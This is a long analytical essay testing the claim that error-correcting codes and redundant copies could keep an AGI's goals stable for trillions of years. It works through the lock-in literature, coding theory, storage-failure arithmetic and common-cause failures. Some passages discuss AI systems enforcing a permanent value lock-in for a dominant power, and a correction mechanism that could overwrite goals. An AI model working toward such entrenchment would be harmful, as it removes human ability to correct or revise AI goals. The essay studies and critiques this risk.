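# Error correction and redundancy as an argument for trillion-year stability of AI goals

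## The claim that an AI's goals could be kept for trillions of years

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is a lasting reduction in the ways some important feature of the world could turn out, such as who holds power or which values the powerful act on. Some analysts argue that advanced AI could make lock-in last far longer than any human regime has. An AI system is software, and engineers already know how to keep software intact. They use error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a computer can find and fix a limited number of errors, and they keep copies in several places. If the same methods work for whatever data hold an AI's goals, those goals might survive unchanged for millions or even trillions of years.

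*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest statement of the idea. The storage argument takes up about three of its nearly forty pages, though a reader who sees only that argument can easily mistake it for the whole case. Much of the rest of the paper discusses how to give an AI the intended goal, whether experience would change that goal, and how natural disasters, rebels or aliens might affect an institution run by such systems.

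### Lock-in, AGI and goals

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about its long-run outcome, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. They care most about global value lock-in. Powerful actors might come to hold many different values before such an event, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt others. A lock-in that ends before civilisation does can still count if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

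They considered an older wording by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which key aspects of a civilisation become almost impossible to change, but rejected it because it is hard to say for whom the change is impossible. An AI built to dislike a certain change may be able to make it but never do so. They admit that their own wording also has a drawback, since it puts a group that rashly freezes its first guess about a good society in the same class as a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

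On this definition, keeping one AI's goal intact could lead to lock-in but is not enough by itself, because an AI without power would not cause lock-in even if its goal were perfectly preserved.

The authors use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI sophisticated enough that someone could build a system to do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They have roughly human-level systems in mind, because we understand that level better and the argument does not seem to need superintelligence. They do not expect extreme stability to become feasible as soon as AGI arrives, since developing AI with the right stabilising traits could take further time.

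Finnveden and colleagues define an AGI as having a goal when it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving that goal, and does so at least as well as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated human. Any mistakes it makes must be accidental, so it never takes an action optimised to destabilise the institution whose goal it shares.

That definition is in terms of conduct and mentions no file, formula or region of memory, so comparing an AI's bits with a reference copy cannot show whether the AI still has its goal without a further premise connecting the bits to the conduct. A bit error is a stored or computed bit that differs from what it should be. Goal corruption is any unintended change in the goal a system pursues, whatever the cause. Error-correcting codes and redundant copies act directly on bit errors, but the claim about trillions of years concerns goal corruption.

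### Why digital minds look easier to preserve

For most of history people passed their aims on by word of mouth, and each generation altered them. Writing helped a lot, but a text records only a small part of what its author thought. Finnveden and colleagues use the Bible as an example. Its authors still influence the world, but they did not write down enough for anyone to find out what they would have said about a moral dilemma created by a new technology.

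A stored mind would not have this limit. If engineers learn to emulate a human brain in software, an institution could store a person's whole mind and question it at any level of detail. Otherwise, it could store an AGI designed to understand a particular set of values and question that instead. The paper's examples of what such a mind might preserve are a rule that civilisation makes its decisions democratically, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, and a standing instruction to do what some group of people would have wanted.

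Institutions also lose their aims when the people in charge die. A successor sees things differently, and a regime has to get through dozens of successions to last a thousand years. AGI systems do not age, and no single accident or assassination removes a system that runs in many places.

It is unclear how much past instability this would have prevented, and the cited evidence is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg estimated from data on dictators that without ageing the average one would stay in power only four years longer. Both claims could be true if most dictators fall to coups, wars and revolts long before old age matters, while the few regimes that survive these change mainly when a leader dies. In that case, immortality would add the most stability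 to institutions that were already secure.

Preserving a goal does not prevent a regime from ending in other ways. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war, and a perfect record of Nazi doctrine would not have prolonged it. Finnveden and colleagues address invasion, revolt and disruptive technology separately, by assuming an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. Much of the trillion-year claim therefore depends on that assumption.

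### Where the claim comes from

In 2012, Carl Shulman made a similar point about whether settlers spreading through space could keep their original values. The physicist Jess Riedel began a fuller case in the informal *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Riedel argued that an AGI with stable goals could feasibly make those goals permanent, and listed the questions this depends on.

The same year, Holden Karnofsky cited Riedel's notes in support of a much more widely discussed thesis. He had argued in a series of essays that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, partly because it might lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he conceded that his treatment of this last idea was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. He still found lock-in plausible, because digital people need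 not die and a government that controls the server controls everything on it. He pointed to digital error correction and the notes to support the claim that such stability could last billions of years.

Karnofsky thought technology was much less likely to eliminate competition between societies than other sources of change. A government with total control at home can still face attack from abroad. A post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog had raised this objection to the original series, and Karnofsky answered only that competition might or might not last. One power could gain a decisive lead, the major powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space could prove easier to defend than to attack.

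*AGI and Lock-in*, which Finnveden and colleagues published on the Effective Altruism Forum on October 29, 2022, supplied much of the missing report. Finnveden was the lead author, and many of the ideas came from Shulman. The paper grew partly out of an unfinished document that Riedel had written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The most prominent restatement since then is by the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks the 2022 definition of lock-in is the best he knows, but finds the term awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in the central cases rulers could change course but never will. He prefers to speak of effects that could easily have been different, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change the expected value of the future.

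In his version of the argument, a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution and gives it the means to do so. It also stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves) in many locations, and periodically reloads the original to check on successors that have gone on learning. He compares this reloading to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what they meant. With all this in place, he writes, the constitution "could operate indefinitely". His recap omits his predecessors' doubts about whether the checking would catch everything.

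MacAskill argues that rulers who can secure their position for ten years can use those years to secure the next twenty, then forty, and so on, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. Finnveden and colleagues had already made the same point about building up stability gradually. Stages of 10, 20, 40 years and so on add up to 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years after n stages, which passes a trillion at the thirty-seventh. If each stage, once reached, has a 99% probability of holding, the probability that all 37 hold is 0.99³⁷, or about 69%. At 90% per stage, it is about 2%. So nobody needs trillion-year reliability at the outset, but the later stages must be very reliable over enormous spans, and the argument from error correction is needed to show that they can be.

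The founder of Formation Research, an organisation that works on lock-in risk, took up the storage argument in "Digital Error Correction and Lock-In", published on April 8, 2025 under the name alamerton. He accepts the 2022 claim about storage and concludes from it that a digital ruler could keep its exact configuration without error in perpetuity, which is a stronger conclusion than the one drawn in 2022. He regards this as a danger, so he looks for ways to defeat the error correction, such as adding random noise to a running system's weights. In a later post, *Here Are The Pathways*, he defines lock-in more loosely, as some feature of the world staying stable for centuries, millennia or longer, and allows that MacAskill's term may be more precise. Error correction could produce lock-in in this looser sense by working for centuries rather than a trillion years.

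The number of people and groups who accept this claim is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because their arguments all derive from Riedel's work. Karnofsky relied on Riedel's notes, the 2022 paper developed Riedel's draft, MacAskill recaps the 2022 paper, and Formation Research starts from one section of it. The later versions could easily have repeated an oversight in the original.

### The strong form in five premises

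In its strongest form the argument runs from the reliability of storage straight to the permanence of goals. It needs five premises.

1. A finite string of bits can hold the whole goal.
2. Engineers can make random bit errors as rare as they like at modest cost.
3. Errors are independent, or else they are local and someone notices them.
4. The correction machinery works and is honest.
5. An unchanged string means an unchanged goal in action.

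Premise 1 is easy to satisfy once digital minds exist, because a digital mind is already a finite string of bits. The institution can store a mind that understands the values, rather than a written description of them, and run it when a hard case arises. Finnveden and colleagues expect such a mind to give "(mostly) unambiguous judgments of novel situations". The word "mostly" matters because even a perfectly preserved mind may give an unclear answer to a question nobody foresaw.

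The second premise comes from coding theory, but in practice it also depends on the hardware. When a reader asked about storage over a billion years, Finnveden replied that an error-correcting code does not help once a magnetic hard drive has lost its magnetism, so the hardware must either be designed not to age or be replaced regularly.

Errors are independent when the probability that they all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. In theory, independence makes redundancy very effective. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that three copies all fail is one in a billion. But errors are not independent when a meteor hits a computer and destroys every bit at once. The 2022 paper does not assume independence for such large events. Its argument is that they are rare, that people tend to notice them, and that an institution with copies in distant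 places can replace each lost copy before losing the next. The second half of premise 3 summarizes this argument, which does not settle what happens when damage is widespread and goes unnoticed.

Premise 4 concerns the correction machinery, meaning the hardware, software and agents that compare copies of the goal, decide which is right and rewrite the rest. Whoever or whatever makes that decision has the power to write a new goal into every copy. An honest corrector does not use this power to replace the original goal with one it prefers. Over such long periods the corrector would consist of AI systems, so this premise assumes for the corrector much of the stability that the argument is supposed to establish for the goal.

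Without premise 5, the first four premises show only that a record of the AI's goals could be preserved. An AI that acts in the world learns new facts and forms new habits, so its behavior may change even though the reference copy of its goals does not.

None of the writers above defends all five in these words. Karnofsky comes close when he briefly describes digital error correction as keeping spare copies, which a society could use to "roll back anything that changes for any reason". This is much broader than the term's usual meaning. An error-correcting code repairs bits that differ from what a mathematical rule requires, without anyone having to judge whether the difference is an improvement. Rolling back a society, or a mind that has learned something, requires a judge to decide which changes count as errors. The code's reliability does not make the judge reliable, and much of the appeal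 of the trillion-year figure comes from treating error-correcting codes and this kind of rollback as one technique.

### What the 2022 authors assert

Finnveden and colleagues make a more careful claim, that given AGI and actors willing to invest in stability, people could build a highly stable institution. They only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to. They allow that perhaps almost no one would choose to set up an institution whose goal they could not later revise, and that most people might eventually agree about what is good anyway. They do remark in passing that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually.

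They also grade their confidence in each part of the argument. The preservation of information and the protection of a dominant institution against disruption both "seem solid", but they are somewhat less certain about getting AI systems to adopt the intended goal and keep it. They know of no particular credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They say that error correction does not guard against changes that come from correct processing of data, which amounts to rejecting premise 5. They rely instead on institutional safeguards, including frequent resets and supervision by other AI systems, and judge it more likely than not that an institution could use these to practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to remove.

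Their confidence also depends on the length of time. They are most sure about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long by stagnating. If it gives up growth and new technology, its AI systems have little left to learn and so little reason to change. They are less sure about billions of years. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so the institution must learn to travel to other stars before it halts progress. Unknown physics also becomes a worry, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for a few centuries.

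They think contact with aliens is the most likely thing to upset a lock-in on this scale. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible. They consider the arguments to support a weaker claim fairly robustly, namely that such a society is at least plausibly possible, which they translate into a subjective probability of 20% or more. Both probabilities are about whether a whole society of this kind could exist, with its weapons, power supply and ships. Neither is an estimate of how likely stored goals are to survive or how likely it is that anyone will build such a society.

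## How codes and copies reduce storage errors

Premise 2, that engineers can make random bit errors as rare as they like at modest cost, has the firmest support of the five, at least while the data only sit in storage. Coding theorists worked out the essentials in the late 1940s for telephone lines and early computers, and the same theory applies to disk drives. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), treats a drive as a communication channel that delivers its message to the same place at a later time. Some bits come out wrong because a patch of magnetic material has flipped or the reading circuit has misfired. An engineer can build a better drive, though each improvement costs more than the last, or keep the existing drive and protect the data with an error-correcting code.

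### Repetition and majority vote

The simplest code stores every bit several times. With three copies, 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, and the computer reads each group by majority vote. If noise flips one bit, turning 000 into 001, the vote still gives 0. But if it flips two bits, turning 111 into 010, the vote wrongly gives 0, and nothing in the output shows the error.

Suppose each stored bit flips with probability f, independently of the others. If three copies of a bit are read by majority vote, the result is wrong when exactly two copies flip, with probability 3f²(1 − f), or when all three do, with probability f³. In MacKay's example, a drive gets one bit in ten wrong. Keeping three copies lowers the error rate to 0.027 + 0.001, or about 3%, a small improvement for triple the storage. A drive good enough to sell needs an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁵, and MacKay calculates that reaching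 this by repetition would take about sixty of the faulty drives.

Repetition reduces errors far more when the hardware is already reliable. If one bit in a million flips, three copies give an error rate of about three in a trillion. A majority vote among N copies fails only when more than half of them flip, so every two extra copies multiply the error rate by roughly f (strictly, by up to 4f, because more combinations of flips can produce a wrong majority).

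### Hamming's code

Repetition is wasteful because it adds two extra bits for each data bit, even though most data bits are fine. The mathematician Richard Hamming found a better method while working with relay computers at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two or three of the 8,900 relays in a pair of these machines failed each day. The machines could detect the failures but often abandoned the computation, which was a nuisance when they ran unattended over a weekend. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) showed how a machine could also locate the wrong bit.

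His small code uses seven bits to hold four. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. The machine sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- check A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The number 12 is 1100 in binary, and becomes 0111100 when its check bits are added. If the fifth bit flips, the machine reads 0111000. Check A fails because its four positions contain one 1, which is an odd number. Check B passes because its positions contain two, and check C fails because its positions contain one. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the results in the order C, B, A are 101, which is binary for 5. The fifth bit is therefore the wrong one, and the machine flips it back.

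This works because any two valid seven-bit words differ in at least three places, so a word with one error is still closer to the original than to any other valid word. Two errors in the same word cause a wrong repair. If bits 5 and 6 both flip, the machine reads 0111010, checks A and B fail, and the result is 011, or 3. The machine then flips bit 3, which was correct, and ends up with 0101010. That is the valid word for the number 2, so it passes every check. A repair can therefore make an error undetectable. Hamming added an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even. With it, the machine can still fix one error and can also detect two, in which case it can look for another copy.

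The seven-bit code takes 1.75 times the original space, compared with three times for triple repetition, and longer blocks take much less space per data bit. The k check bits need a different pattern for an error at each position in the block, plus one for no error, so 2ᵏ must be at least the block length plus one. Twenty check bits are enough for a million data bits. But a longer block is more likely to suffer two errors before anyone repairs it, so long blocks also need codes that can fix several errors at once.

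### What Shannon proved

Shannon (1948) proved in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that error rates can be brought near zero with a limited storage overhead. Before then, people generally believed that this would require overhead without limit, as repetition does. Every noisy channel of the kind he studied has a capacity, which for storage is the number of data bits that each stored bit can reliably carry. At any rate below capacity, some code makes the probability of error as small as desired, but no code can do this at rates above capacity.

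For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability f, the capacity is

C = 1 − [f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f))].

MacKay's drive with f = 0.1 has a capacity of about 0.53, so slightly less than two stored bits per data bit are enough. Two such drives can therefore replace the sixty needed with repetition, and the same two can also achieve an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻²⁴. MacKay cautions that the theorem is about very long blocks, and the block required for a given error rate may not fit on a gigabyte drive. The engineer would then need two larger drives to make one good large drive.

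Long blocks help because the fraction of flipped bits in them is almost certain to be close to f, so a code only has to correct about that fraction. Shannon imagined assigning messages to long strings at random, and averaged the error rate over every possible assignment. If the data rate is below capacity, the probability that a damaged string could be mistaken for some other message falls exponentially with the length of the block. The average error rate is therefore tiny for long blocks, and at least one code must do as well as the average. The proof does not identify that code, and Shannon called the method "generally impractical" as a way of finding codes. Engineers later found good codes by other means, and Finnveden and colleagues note that the best modern ones come close to capacity.

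The theorem does not cover every kind of damage. Its standard form, as in the University of Washington's *Shannon's Channel-Coding Theorem*, is for discrete memoryless channels. "Discrete" means that the channel carries a limited set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, and "memoryless" means that noise affects each symbol independently. Finnveden and colleagues cite a version that allows some dependence, provided that only a fixed number of preceding bits affect each bit. Neither version covers a fire that destroys the whole drive, so shared causes of failure need separate treatment. The theorem also never guarantees an error probability of exactly zero. Even a tiny daily risk adds up over a long enough time, so the calculation has to include the length of time.

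### A petabyte for a billion years

A reader of the 2022 paper objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that any amount of redundancy will fail given enough time. The reader asked how much larger a petabyte of data would have to become to keep the chance of any error in a billion years under 1%. Finnveden replied with a calculation, which the paper now links to.

A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Finnveden took his error rate of 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ errors per byte per month in ordinary computer memory from a programmers' question-and-answer site. Dividing by eight bits per byte and thirty days per month gives about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day. He thought this was probably pessimistic, since memory chips are more volatile than storage devices and nobody had optimised these chips for stability.

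Finnveden's error rate is reasonable, although its source is casual. *Keeping Bits Safe* (Rosenthal, 2010) describes a study at the physics laboratory CERN in which a program wrote large files to the laboratory's storage systems and checked them over six months. About 1.2 in every billion bytes were permanently corrupted with no error reported. Rosenthal calculates from this that a bit's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of having flipped, is at most 200 million years. Finnveden's rate implies a half-life of about 127 million years. The two figures agree partly by luck, because most of CERN's systems already corrected errors internally and the study counted only the errors that remained.

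In Finnveden's scheme, the computer keeps N copies of each bit and uses the majority value whenever it needs that bit. Once a day it compares the copies and rewrites any that disagree with the majority. A bit is permanently corrupted only if more than half of its copies flip between checks. A billion years would include 3.65 × 10¹¹ of these daily checks.

A single copy can't be compared with others to find errors. The expected number of flips per bit is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹, or about 5.5, and the probability that a bit never flips is e⁻⁵·⁵, or about 0.4%.

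With three copies of each bit, a group fails when two copies flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily probability is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²². Over a billion years, the probability of failure is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per group. Each bit is then very safe, but a petabyte has so many bits that some will still go wrong. Finnveden estimated about a million, but multiplying these figures gives nearly two million.

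With five copies, a failure requires three to flip on the same day, and there are ten ways to choose the three. The daily probability for each bit is therefore 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻³². Multiplying by the number of days and the number of bits gives about 0.0001 expected failures in the whole petabyte, so the probability that all of it survives is about 99.99%.

Finnveden then allowed for larger accidents, such as an earthquake shattering a drive or an operator erasing a file instead of copying it. He supposed five sites, each with its own complete store and a 0.1% chance of losing it on any day, or about one loss every three years, which he considered too high for a careful operator. If staff notice every loss immediately and replace the store within a day, the data disappear only when all five sites fail on the same day. The probability of that is 10⁻¹⁵ per day, so the data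 have a 99.96% chance of surviving a billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites requires 25 times the original storage.

Only some of these figures can be checked directly. The raw error rate is easy to measure, since five copies of a petabyte would suffer about 600,000 flips a day. If flips are independent, two of them should land in the same group of five about once in 150 years, and three about once in ten trillion years. Nobody can wait long enough to observe a triple flip, but an operator who found double flips every week would know within a month that the flips were not independent and that the ten-trillion-year estimate had no basis. Rosenthal similarly criticizes storage vendors who quote a mean time to data loss of millions of years, because they get these figures from models of how components behave, not from observation.

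### From a billion years to a trillion

Finnveden stopped at a billion years, but the same formulas work for a trillion. The number of days goes up a thousandfold, to 3.65 × 10¹⁴, and so does each expected number of failures.

| Protection | One billion years | One trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of each bit | about 2 million wrong bits | about 2 billion wrong bits |
| 5 copies of each bit | 99.99% chance of no error | 91% chance of no error |
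| 7 copies of each bit | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ expected failures | about 5 × 10⁻¹² expected failures |
| 5 sites | 99.96% chance of survival | 69% chance of survival |
| 6 sites | over 99.9999% chance of survival | 99.96% chance of survival |

Over a trillion years, five copies of each bit are not quite enough, because the expected number of failures rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. With seven copies, which is far more than enough, a group fails only if four copies flip on the same day. The probability of that is 35 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)⁴, so the chance of losing even one bit of the petabyte is about five in a trillion. Adding one site is enough, because a sixth site cuts the daily risk by a factor of a thousand, which cancels the thousandfold increase in days. Keeping seven copies at each of six sites takes 42 times the original storage, compared with 25 times for a billion years.

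The reason is that time enters the cost only through its logarithm. Suppose there are M sites, each with a probability q of loss on any day. Over D days the expected number of total losses is D × qᴹ. To hold that at some small target F, the institution needs

M = log(D/F) / log(1/q).

When q is one in a thousand, each additional site pays for a thousand times as many days.

The rule for bits has the same form. Let p be the daily probability that a bit flips, B the number of data bits, and N = 2k + 1 the number of copies. A group fails when k + 1 copies flip on the same day. There are at most 4ᵏ ways to choose those copies, so the expected number of failures over D days is no more than B × D × p × (4p)ᵏ. At Finnveden's error rate, 4p is 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so each extra pair of copies allows at least sixteen billion times as many days for the same bound on expected failures. The bound depends on the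 product of B and D, so keeping a thousand petabytes for a billion years takes as many copies as keeping one petabyte for a trillion years.

Because of this logarithm, "trillions of years" is a less extravagant claim than it sounds. As far as random errors are concerned, anyone who accepts the calculation for a billion years has almost no reason to reject it for a trillion. The doubtful steps in the argument are already present at a billion years, or even a thousand.

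No fixed number of copies lasts forever, though. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculated how fast the number must grow to give a nonzero chance of surviving forever. If each copy has a probability µ of destruction in each period, all N copies are destroyed in the same period with probability µᴺ. The chance of surviving every period stays above zero only if the sum of these risks over all future time is finite. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that it is enough for N to grow as the logarithm of time to a base a, for any a between 1 and 1/µ. The risk in period t is then t raised to a power below −1, so the risks have a finite sum.

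Finnveden's sites show how slow this growth is. If the institution keeps five sites for the first 10¹¹ days (about 270 million years), six until 27 billion years, seven until 2.7 trillion, and so on, it adds one site each time its age increases a hundredfold. Its risk of losing everything is then at most 1 in 10,000 in the first stage, 1 in 100,000 in the second, 1 in a million in the third, and so on, which adds up to about 0.011% over all time. If it instead added a site each time its age grew a thousandfold, every stage would carry about the same risk, and it would eventually lose everything. Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copies fail independently and are replaced much faster than they are destroyed, but they expect shared risks to eventually dominate in practice.

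### What has to happen every day

All of these figures depend on repair. Suppose the five sites had the same 0.1% daily risk but nobody replaced a lost one. Each site would last 1,000 days on average, and the last of the five would be lost after an average of about 2,300 days, or a little over six years. With the same amount of storage and replacement within a day, the average time until all five are lost is 10¹⁵ days, or 2.7 trillion years.

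Prompt detection matters nearly as much. If staff took a month to notice and replace a lost site, each site would have about a 3% chance of being missing in any given month, and the average time to total loss would fall from 2.7 trillion years to about 3.4 million. Using nine sites would make up for the delay and restore the billion-year figure, provided that someone eventually noticed each loss, since a corrupted copy gives no protection even if it is still counted as a good one.

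Even with the codes that Shannon's theorem allows, a drive needs repair, because its capacity falls the longer it is left untouched. After a billion years at Finnveden's error rate, each bit has flipped five or six times on average, and reading it is almost the same as tossing a coin. The capacity formula then gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even an ideal code would need more than four billion stored bits for each data bit. Over a single day, capacity falls short of perfect by less than one part in a billion. Daily repair divides the billion years into hundreds of billions of one-day intervals, in each of which only a tiny fraction of the bits flip.

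Even that is too optimistic about the buried drive, because it assumes that the drive still works, and no code can make up for the ageing that Finnveden warned of. Rosenthal is sceptical of media that supposedly do not age. He points out that a petabyte would fill 200,000 of the synthetic stone DVDs that were supposed to last a thousand years, and that a lot can happen to that many discs in a century.

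The scheme needs regular drive replacement, electricity without long interruptions, and enough bandwidth to read all the data. Checking one petabyte daily requires reading about 11.6 gigabytes a second, continuously, for each copy. In 2010, Rosenthal considered a monthly check of a petabyte an impressive feat, but a modern data centre could manage a daily one.

Finnveden states most of these conditions himself. He writes that the scheme requires a functioning civilisation, but that the argument for lock-in already assumed one, and that the civilisation's essential parts could run on similarly protected hardware. This is a fair reply to the reader's question about bits. However, the 99.99% is conditional on unbroken maintenance for about two hundred thousand times as long as the history of writing, and he does not estimate the probability of that. He also treats voting errors as negligible,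 and concedes that he did not carefully justify the choice of a day between passes, and that very frequent rewriting might introduce more errors than it removes.

Eubanks (2008) studied how electronic data, or anything else, could survive forever, and distinguishes between surviving by being many and surviving by being smart. Natural selection relies on numbers, while a civilisation or any other single subject has to rely on intelligence. Most of the lifespan in Finnveden's scheme comes from somebody noticing damage and responding to it, even though the scheme looks like a case of being many.

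### Whether the storage is affordable

The same reader then objected that if 24 of every 25 units of storage go to redundancy, a civilisation that competes with others might be badly weakened. Finnveden agreed that this would be a serious handicap if it applied to every bit the civilisation ever used. But only a few crucial files need so much redundancy, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, and storing those is cheap. By Rosenthal's figures, keeping one petabyte online on disk cost about $1.05 million a year in 2008, so 25 copies would have cost about $26 million a year, and the British Library estimated that storage costs were falling by 30% annually. A government could easily pay that, and an institution that ran the planet could pay it even more easily.

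The factor of 25 is also higher than necessary. In a mailing list discussion about where a galaxy-sized mind would keep its backup, someone doubted that such a mind could spare half its matter for duplicates. Witham replied in *Re: Galaxy brain problem* (1997) that it would not have to, because recovering one lost bit out of m takes only about log₂(m) check bits.

Applied to Finnveden's petabyte, that makes an enormous difference. The BCH codes, a family that generalises Hamming's, can correct any three errors in a block of 32,767 bits with 45 check bits. With daily repair, that gives the petabyte about a 99.98% chance of surviving a billion years without error. Sixty check bits correct four errors and bring the expected number of failures over a trillion years down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The overhead is under 0.2%, where Finnveden's repetition adds 400%. (Repetition has the advantage that a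 computer can vote on results while it runs, which matters for a working mind more than for a file in a vault.)

Coding data across sites gives the same protection as full copies with less storage. An institution can divide the data among ten sites so that any five are enough to rebuild everything, which takes twice the original storage. At a 0.1% daily risk per site, the data have a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years. With twenty sites, any ten of which are enough, the storage is still only double and the risk over a trillion years is negligible. However, the institution has to find twenty sites that fail independently, and no single site holds a complete mind it could start up alone.

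In the same 1997 thread, Sandberg compared a memory that keeps a spare of every item with one that uses the same space for twice as many items and no spares. If p is the probability that an item fails, pairs of items decay at a rate proportional to p² and single items at a rate proportional to p. Over the long run, the memory with spares is worth 1/(2p) times as much as the other, so keeping spares is better whenever p is below one half. The comparison assumes that all items are equally valuable and that the owner cares about the distant future as much as the present.

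The forum exchange depended on the same supposition. The reader wondered whether even a single world power with no rivals might accept some risk of drift in exchange for, say, ten times as much usable storage in the meantime. Finnveden doubted it, because a power whose values can be satisfied with limited resources would be rich enough to spare the storage easily. If the power always wanted more, it would see that most of the resources it could ever have lie far out in space and far in the future, and would guard its values all the more carefully. He also suggested that random errors in an advanced civilisation might act less like a gentle change of opinion and more like cancer, splitting it into squabbling factions that a united enemy could conquer. Even an institution that did not mind a change of values would then want to prevent such errors. He allowed that a power might still decide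 the extra copies are not worth having if it cares less about later times or does not much mind the most likely kinds of drift.

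## Errors that hit many copies at once

Finnveden arrives at long lifespans by multiplying small risks together, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Events A and B are independent when P(A | B) = P(A), meaning that learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other.

If two sites are on the same flood plain, a flood that reaches one will probably reach the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines it as several components failing from a shared root cause. Nuclear engineers led the work on such failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance on modelling them to an American reactor safety study of 1975.

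### The beta-factor model

In the simplest model, a fraction β of a component's failure rate comes from common causes, and the other 1 − β comes from independent failures. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature and improper maintenance among its examples of common causes. In PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a common cause always makes every component in the group fail.

For M sites that each have a daily risk q, the expected number of total losses over D days is then roughly

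D × [βq + ((1 − β)q)ᴹ].

The second term is the earlier calculation for independent sites, and it shrinks with each new site. The first term does not contain M, so adding sites does not change it.

Suppose an institution with six sites accepts a 1% chance of losing everything over a trillion years. It can then lose all six sites at most 0.01/10¹², or 10⁻¹⁴, times a year. If each site has a 0.1% risk of failing each day, it fails 0.365 times a year on average. So β, the fraction of site failures whose cause also destroys the other five sites, must be below 10⁻¹⁴/0.365, which is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 37 trillion.

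| Value of β | Average time until one event destroys every site |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years |
| 1% | 270 years |
| one in a million | 2.7 million years |
| 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 100 trillion years |

Ordinary industrial equipment is far from the last row. The blog post *Typical Common Cause* gives a generic starting estimate from American nuclear guidance, with β at 5.2% at the 70% confidence level and 18.1% at the 95% level. These figures are second-hand and describe equipment in a power plant, so sites on different continents should do much better. But they show how quickly extra copies stop helping. If β is 5%, one site lasts 1,000 days on average and two last nearly 54 years. A third adds about a year, and all further sites combined add about eight hours.

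No failure record could show that β is small enough. That would require 37 trillion failures, and six sites at this risk together have about two a year, so collecting that many would take 17 trillion years.

β is also an awkward target, because a careful operator has fewer ordinary failures and the shared ones then make up a larger fraction of the total. The limit that stays the same for every operator is the rate of 10⁻¹⁴ a year. The model is pessimistic in assuming that every common cause is total, when many would spare some sites. The question for premise 3 is therefore how often something reaches all of them.

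### How often separate systems fail together

If a program has a design flaw, every copy gives the same wrong answer to the same input, so copying doesn't protect against the flaw. N-version programming attempts to solve this by having separate teams write different programs to the same specification, then choosing the answer by vote.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared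 the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, when only about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently at the same individual rates. The gap is far larger for three or more programs, which failed together in 704 cases, when independence predicts about one in two million. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

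Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that an average program failed in about 700 cases per million, while two or more programs in a random group of three failed together in about 37 per million. That makes the group about 19 times as reliable as a single program. It would have been more than 600 times as reliable if the programs had failed independently.

The shared faults were mistakes that competent people make. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggested, as one explanation, that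 some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately still go wrong in the same places. They cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications and did not mean that the method never works.

N-version programming was long limited mostly to safety-critical systems because it was expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again because language models now write programs cheaply. Versions written by the same model might well share more faults than the students' programs did.

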